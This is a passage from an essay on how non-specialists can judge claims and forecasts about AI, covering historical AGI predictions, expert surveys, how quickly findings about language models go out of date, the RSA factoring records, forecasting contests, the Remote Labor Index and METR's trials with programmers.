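Leaving aside people who think AGI has already arrived, the second premise is true, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Until the first AGI exists, every forecast that has come due must have failed, whether AGI is two years away or two hundred. Similarly, every claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis had failed until one succeeded in November 2026. The failures show that many forecasters were too confident, which is a good reason to widen the range around any new date, but they can't show that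 AGI will never arrive.

The best-known systematic study of these forecasts is by Armstrong and Sotala. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. The dates were often 50 years apart. Of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). Forecasters may have retired before anyone can check predictions that far ahead.

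They also tested the idea that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data didn't support the idea.

The study's most quoted conclusion, that experts' forecasts look just like those of non-experts, turned out to rest on a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column they took to identify experts actually recorded how each forecast was made. "Expert authority" meant that it relied on expert opinion without further argument. I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups, and Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the disputed Minsky quotation in Life, was counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the figures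 by occupation:

| Who made the forecast | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but people who had chosen to work on AGI were much more optimistic than other AI researchers. This may be because they knew more about AGI, or because people who think it is near are more likely to work on it. A journalist who asks only AGI researchers will get earlier dates than one who asks the whole field.

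The sample is also biased. Someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to publish a date than someone who has no idea, and people remember and collect the boldest dates. Muehlhauser found that most early publications gave no timetable. Armstrong also reduced each survey to its median answer, so a poll of dozens of scientists counted the same as one enthusiast's guess. Only 15 of the 95 forecasts had failed by 2012, mostly because the others' dates had not yet passed.

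The third premise depends on the reference class, the past cases with which one compares a new claim. AGI forecasts are the right comparison for an executive who says AGI will arrive by 2028, but not for a company that says its cars will be driving passengers in Atlanta next year. Product dates have a better record than AGI forecasts, though still a poor one. Five of the seven promises about driverless cars described earlier plainly missed their dates. That list is biased too, because it contains famous promises and three of the five failures were Tesla's, while Waymo mostly kept its promises.

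The third class of claims is about what a system can do now. The 1954 translations, o3's mathematics score and Maverick's place in the chatbot ranking were all genuine results, but each applied to something narrower than the audience supposed. For such claims, the past record is a reason to ask exactly what the system did and under what conditions, rather than to assume the company made the result up.

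The methods have changed, as optimists usually reply, and the failure of hand-written rules in the 1960s and in Cyc is weak evidence about systems that learn from data. But the Fifth Generation project had new methods too. New methods should raise confidence much only if they overcome the obstacle that stopped the old ones. Language models have overcome ambiguity and much of the problem of common sense, which defeated earlier programs.

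It is harder to know which obstacles remain. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that needs only work and money, which people forecast fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, whose age, they wrote, hinted that it "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved". The proof came 14 years later, with a great deal of help from a machine. If AI can now supply some of these insights, past rates of progress are a less reliable guide in both mathematics and AI.

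### When experts expected too little

People tell many more stories about experts who promised too much than about those who expected too little. Two large surveys are a fairer test of expert forecasts because they questioned researchers across the field instead of collecting memorable quotations. In 2016 Katja Grace asked researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences when machines would reach 32 milestones, and 352 replied. She repeated the survey in summer 2022 and got about 740 replies, mostly from different people. About one in five of the researchers she contacted replied, so the results may not represent the whole field.

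Alexander graded both surveys in 2023. The 2016 group did well. Six milestones came later than its median forecast and six came earlier, and it correctly guessed that AI would write a passable high school history essay in 2023.

The 2022 group did much worse. Nine milestones had happened before its median dates, and none on time or late. All the group's dates were in 2024 or later, so by 2023 a milestone could only be early or undecided, which makes that score a little unfair. But the group had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening as soon as they did. If its probabilities had been right, about three of the 32 milestones at most should have come that early. Three of the nine had already happened when the researchers answered. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the group expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three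 months after the survey, though the median forecasts for them ranged from four to ten years.

One product caused five of the misses, so they were not independent, but they still suggest that many researchers weren't following progress outside their own specialty. Alexander thinks respondents partly chose a length of time that sounded right for a task's difficulty, whatever the year. Over the six years between the surveys, the median forecast date moved three years later. It wouldn't have moved if people had named fixed dates, and it would have moved by six years if they had always said "about six years from now".

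The researchers were furthest off on mathematics. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. AI had done it by 2026. But the 2016 group also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and none could when Alexander graded the survey. Even the experts made the mistake Mitchell describes about which tasks are easy or hard for AI.

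Experts' answers about human-level AI depended heavily on the wording of the question. Asked in 2016 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, they gave a median date of 2061. The median was 2138 when the question was about automating every occupation. An outsider who has seen only one of these dates has little reason to trust it.

Findings about what AI can't do also go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if they estimated that 20% or less of the original effect remained by the end of that period. For example, researchers found in 2023 that 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake. That finding would expire once the rate fell to 11%, and some of the newest models now rarely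 invent a citation.

| Verdict in September 2026 | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long documents |
| Weakened | 17 | Social biases, susceptibility to requests designed to bypass safety rules |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly about preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | Models preferring their own answers when acting as judges |

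Most of the 50 findings had expired or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. The original studies may still have been right when they were published, and at least one weakness, models' preference for their own answers, has grown. The findings were widely cited, and companies are especially likely to fix famous flaws, so obscure weaknesses may last longer. Findings were judged expired based on the trend across models, so some individual models may still have the problem.

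Many studies also test models that already have successors by the time the studies appear. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Among those from 2026 for which she could identify a successor to the newest model tested, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Peer review only partly explains the lag. Of the overtaken journal articles with usable records, about 81% reached the journal after the successor's release.

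*The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes an April 2026 paper reporting that doctoral students "consistently outperform" generative AI on some kinds of exam question. It tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The paper acknowledged this limitation, but a reader who saw only the main claim would have learned little about the AI of 2026.

A study of old models doesn't show whether newer ones are better. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes a study which found that using chatbots for therapy may breach ethical standards. It tested models such as GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku, many of them outdated. Researchers would have to repeat the study on current chatbots to learn whether they are safer, and until then neither critics nor companies should cite it as evidence about them.

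### A sceptic's case and an optimist's

In an ambitious sceptical argument from 2026, Landgrebe and Smith claim that a computer can only run a mathematical model, and that nobody can build an adequate model of human intelligence because it comes from a complex system that keeps changing along with its surroundings. They don't rely on past failures or on any supposed shortage of computing power. Machine learning's usual guarantees require new situations to follow the same statistical pattern as the training data, and they think situations in human life don't.

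A pattern that holds on average across many people can be a terrible guide to what happens to one person over time. One example is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability each round. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once goes from $100 to $150 to $90, and in the long run almost everyone is ruined.

The usual reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that the brain is a physical system, so a powerful enough computer could simulate it. They answer that this would require the exact state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles and everything affecting them, which nobody can measure. That is a good objection to copying a brain, but an AI system doesn't have to copy one to do the same work. Their argument about guarantees would also count against people, who learn from a limited past and face new situations without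 any guarantee, yet usually manage. Their position is also very hard to refute, because they accept that computers can model parts of human behaviour and so can describe any particular success as merely partial.

At the other extreme, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, believes the company has already reached AGI. The best case for his side doesn't depend on trusting him. Language models overcame the obstacles that Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus had thought would stop conventional computers. Most of the well-known weaknesses researchers measured in these models have since faded, often within 15 months. And the surveyed researchers, who had no product to launch, predicted that AI would produce publishable theorems decades later than it did. Someone who had bet against each supposed limit on what AI could do at a computer would have won most of the time, though often after a long wait.

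This is strong evidence that AI will soon do many intellectual tasks it can't do today, but weaker evidence that it can already do nearly all intellectual tasks, because people hear most about the limits AI has overcome. Eleven of Queen and Zou's 50 findings, for example, have persisted or grown stronger. On work at a computer, the optimists have the better argument about where AI is heading, but Brockman's claim that it is already there goes further than the evidence.

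## Evidence a non-specialist can check

Someone who can't settle the argument between sceptics and optimists can still judge many specific claims. It often helps to set aside the technical details and ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

Suppose, using made-up figures, that 100 companies each claim their system can do some difficult task, and 20 of them are right. If companies publish an impressive announcement for 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, readers will see 18 announcements of true claims and 48 of false ones. An announcement should therefore raise a reader's estimate that the claim is true from 20% to 27% (18 of 66).

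Now suppose each system takes a held-out test instead. If 80% of the systems that can do the task pass, but only 5% of those that can't, then 16 capable systems and 4 incapable ones will pass. A pass raises the estimated chance that a system can do the task from 20% to 80% (16 of 20), and a fail lowers it to 5%.

The calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

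A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. The announcement multiplies those odds by 90/60, or 1.5, while the test multiplies them by 80/5, or 16.

The test loses most of its value if companies have seen the questions. If that lets 40% of the incapable systems pass, the multiplier falls from 16 to 2, and a pass raises the estimate only to 33%. Even when the questions are kept secret, a pass raises a 1% estimate to only 14%, so one good result isn't enough to establish an astonishing claim.

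Readers can also easily count the same evidence several times. Ten news articles that all rely on one announcement provide no more evidence than the announcement itself, but a reader who multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each article would end up 94% sure.

Nobody knows the true percentages for a real claim, but an outsider can often tell whether a company would have published much the same post even if its system were no good.

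### A ranking of evidence

The ranking below reflects how hard each kind of evidence is to fake and how little training a reader needs to use it.

| Kind of evidence | Example | How it can mislead | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers that are hard to find and easy to check | RSA numbers factored in September 2026 | The answer can't, but stories about the method can | Multiplication |
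| 2. Open contests | The Metaculus Cup in forecasting | Luck, if there are few questions and many entrants | The final standings |
| 3. Held-out tests | ARC-AGI-3 | Leaked questions or special settings | To know who kept the questions |
| 4. Tests on paid work | The Remote Labor Index of freelance projects | Lenient judges or untypical jobs | To know who judged |
| 5. Randomised trials | The Swedish mammography trial | Measuring the wrong outcome | Some statistics |
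| 6. Public bets and dated forecasts | John McCarthy's £250 bet on computer chess | Vague terms | Patience |
| 7. Sustained use by paying customers | Waymo's rides in Phoenix since 2020 | Customers who misjudge what they get | To know why they pay |

Randomised trials and Lean proofs would rank higher if all that mattered was how hard evidence is to fake. But a layperson can't read most Lean statements, however short. Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time N<sup>o(1)</sup>*, offers a proof of about 35,000 lines and points out that a reader has to check only the 13 lines that state the theorem. Someone who doesn't know Lean can't tell whether those lines match the title.

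### The RSA numbers

RSA is a widely used encryption method. It relies on two huge prime numbers that a computer can multiply almost instantly but can recover from their product only with enormous effort. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of numbers of this kind and challenged people to find their prime factors.

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number with the words "divides RSA-260". Nobody had publicly factored a number as large as RSA-260, which has 260 digits, from the RSA list. Anyone could check Lu's answer by doing the division, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explained. By the next day, Gudipati (2026) had added the factor to a public catalogue of primes as *50286...78379 (130-digits)*.

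Sixteen days after Lu's post, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, which is ten digits longer. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and both factors. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 is 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. This check takes a minute on paper and would catch most typing errors. It would not catch a deliberate fake, because it's easy to invent numbers with the right last digits. Multiplying the full factors would, and that takes a line or two of code in a free programming language such as Python.

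Weis could hardly have published the right factors without factoring the number, unless someone had leaked the original primes. Few claims about AI come with evidence this strong.

The factors don't show how anyone found them, though. Lu at first credited "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American took that as probably a joke, but reported that he had apparently not used AI. It presumed that he had tried primes at random. He can't have found the factors that way, because there are about 3 × 10<sup>127</sup> primes with 130 digits.

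Lu published a technical account six days after his post. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak summary by kjfriedo, explains that Lu used a well-known algorithm and existing open-source software. Cognition's Devin AI agents helped him adapt the software to graphics chips (GPUs). The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000. Readers could confirm the factorization on the first day, but they still have to take Lu's word for how much the AI contributed.

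AI has not broken the encryption that people use today. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used AI to adapt existing software, and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The number Weis factored had 896 bits, while current RSA keys usually have 2,048. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit key by the same method would be about 35 billion times harder. The factoring records still have practical consequences. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports Weis's warning that many organisations with large fleets of GPUs could now break older 1,024-bit keys.

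When a claim should come with an easily checked answer, a missing answer is evidence against the claim. In 2023 a researcher claimed to have cracked 2,048-bit RSA with a quantum computer. Munch-Andersen (2023), in *Claims of factoring 2048-bit RSA*, replied that anyone with a much better method would have proved it by including the solution to a challenge number. Readers could follow this strong argument against the claim without knowing any quantum physics.

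### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems forecast the same events, such as the results of an Ethiopian election. An entrant can't have memorised the answers, because they don't exist yet. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places, according to Agence France-Presse. No AI had won the contest before.

Luck plays a large part because the contest has only about fifty questions (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). The order can also change late. On 20 August a bot called laertes was first, but people were second and third, according to standings reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville compared such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring contest, so this caution goes against his own interest.

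Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, which was too large a gap to explain by chance.

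People did better in the individual rankings, where four of the ten professionals beat every bot. With 274 bots competing, there were many chances for one to come out on top by luck. AI had roughly caught up with professional forecasters as a team, but the summer results don't show that the best bot was better than the best person.

The winning systems are usually specialised products built on models like ChatGPT or Claude, with software that guides them through a long research process, so the contests don't show how well ordinary chatbots forecast. The contests also leave out some useful kinds of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but asks whether it can also forecast what would follow if a certain party won an election. Such forecasts are hard to score because nobody can observe what would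 have happened if the party had lost.

### The Remote Labor Index

Benchmarks often consist of puzzles or exam questions, so it is hard to tell what a high score means in practice. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human judges compare each result with the original professional's work and count it as a success if a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

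When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2. This figure is less independent than the first, which came from the researchers who built the index, because Anthropic was announcing its own product. But Anthropic also reported about 21% for a competitor's model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and it had little reason to exaggerate that score. Even that score is more than eight times the best result from a year earlier.

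A non-specialist can understand a score of 41.3% on the index without knowing how the model works. The agent's work would disappoint the client on more than half of the jobs, so a business would still need someone to check it. The index also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, which may be harder to automate.

### Bets and dated forecasts

A bet can show how confident someone is. A person who risks $1,000 to win $100 must be more than about 91% sure of winning to expect a profit, so offering that bet signals more confidence than saying "very likely". Until the bet is settled, though, it is evidence only of what the person believes. It may not even be good evidence of that if the person is a rich executive who is happy to lose a small bet for the publicity.

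A non-specialist can also check written forecasts if someone keeps them. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links news about AI to numbered forecasts and stores archived copies of its sources. Such a register lets a reader see what a forecaster originally predicted, even if the original page has changed.

A company's profits are more persuasive evidence than its promises, provided an outsider can see the accounts. The founder of an AI forecasting start-up told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events. Alexander believes him. Someone who doesn't know the founder should ask for the trading record and find out how many other people tried the same thing, because when many people gamble, a few will make large profits by luck.

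### What customers and users can tell you

Contract renewals are better evidence than new contracts, because customers who keep paying after years of use have presumably found something they like. More than 50 hospitals, for example, agreed to use Watson for Oncology before anyone had shown that it helped patients. But even experienced users can be wrong about what a product does for them.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI affects the speed of experienced programmers. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use it.

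The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from about 2% to 39%. The programmers also knew their code thoroughly already, and AI may help more with unfamiliar work. But the trial shows that people can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. Ten programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, while 47 new recruits took about 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helped most, the trial underestimated the benefit.

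METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, so the 19% slowdown can't be used to judge AI in late 2026. But the programmers' refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that it makes them faster. They may have preferred it because it made the work less tedious, as some of them might have in the first trial.

### Five questions to ask about a claim

An outsider can use these questions to judge most kinds of evidence:

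1. Who chose the tasks?
2. Who scored the results?
3. How many attempts were there?
4. Could the system have failed publicly?
5. Can other people run the test?

A company that chooses the tasks can pick ones that suit its system, sometimes without meaning to. *We need more science in the judgment of AI* (Lampa, 2026) gives the example of people amazed when a model writes a working computer game from a single request. The web is full of code for such games, so the result is poor evidence that the model can write something new.

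The scorer should have no stake in the result. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose payment doesn't depend on their findings. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's members have close ties to the industry and to charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Some of those charities worry that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so evaluators they fund might overrate AI's abilities. Shared funding makes agreement between evaluators less informative, but it doesn't show that any particular score is wrong.

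Companies often leave out the number of attempts. When OpenAI published ten mathematical proofs in August 2026, it said it had spent less than $2,000 on each, according to Willison (2026). However, noze gave a similar figure as the total for all ten. Willison noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. A customer with a particular problem to solve would need the success rate to estimate the cost.

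A test is much more convincing if the system could have failed publicly, which requires someone to define success beforehand. Lampa warns that people who skip this step tend to adjust their expectations to fit the results.

If other people can run the test, readers can wait for a result from someone with no stake in the claim instead of trusting the first report.

The table applies the questions to one claim from each of the seven cases.

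| Claim | Who chose the tasks? | Who scored? | How many attempts? | Could it fail publicly? | Could others run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 translation demonstration | Its makers | Nobody | Unknown | Barely, since its makers had prepared every sentence | No |
| Simon's 1957 chess forecast | Simon | The rules of chess | One deadline | Yes, by 1967 | Yes |
| Cyc's common sense | Mostly Lenat's team | Mostly Lenat's team | Unknown | Barely, without an agreed test | Only a small public version |
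| Watson's cancer advice | Hospitals, from their own patients | Mostly the hospitals' doctors | Unknown, as some results stayed unpublished | Unlikely, given how the studies worked | Only customers |
| Waymo's low injury rate | Waymo chose the cities, and traffic did the rest | Waymo and insurance researchers | Every driverless mile | Yes | They could recalculate it, but not check the mileage |
| Maverick's Arena rank | Arena's visitors | Arena's visitors | 27 private variants found | Not before release | Only with a different version |
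| The Riemann proof | Riemann, in 1859 | Lean and independent checkers | Unknown, but irrelevant to the proof | Yes, within a day | Yes |

Other claims from the same cases would get different answers. Tesla's 2016 video does badly on all five questions, although it is about driverless cars, like Waymo's record. Outside mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems, but OpenAI had access to most of them and reported o3's score itself. An outsider therefore has to ask the questions again for each claim, even when the company or the technology is familiar.

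Good answers show that people can test a claim, but the claim may still be false. Simon's chess forecast was clear, but the date it gave was thirty years too early. A claim with bad answers may also turn out to be true. Weak evidence should change the reader's estimate very little, whether it was high or low to begin with.

### Claims these questions can't settle

Sometimes an unreleased system produces something outsiders can check, as OpenAI's internal model did with its Navier–Stokes proof. Such a result shows the system could do the task at least once, possibly with human help. Outsiders still can't measure how often it fails or how it handles ordinary work. They would learn even less if OpenAI's executives announced that the company had met their forecast of an internal AGI by the end of 2026. The company would have chosen the tasks, scored them and kept any failures private. Evaluators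 embedded in the company could check some of this, but the public would have to trust them.

Claims to be on the path to AGI are hard to judge because the same evidence can fit different outcomes. The rise in the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3% is what one would expect if current methods lead to AGI, but also if they work well on self-contained computer projects and then stall on jobs that require months of experience or dealing with people. The rise therefore barely changes the odds between those two possibilities. It is strong evidence, however, that progress on paid work had not already stalled in 2025.

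A company that claims to have a path to some goal in AI could make that claim easier to test by naming the hardest remaining obstacles and setting dates for overcoming them, though there may be other obstacles that nobody has recognised yet.
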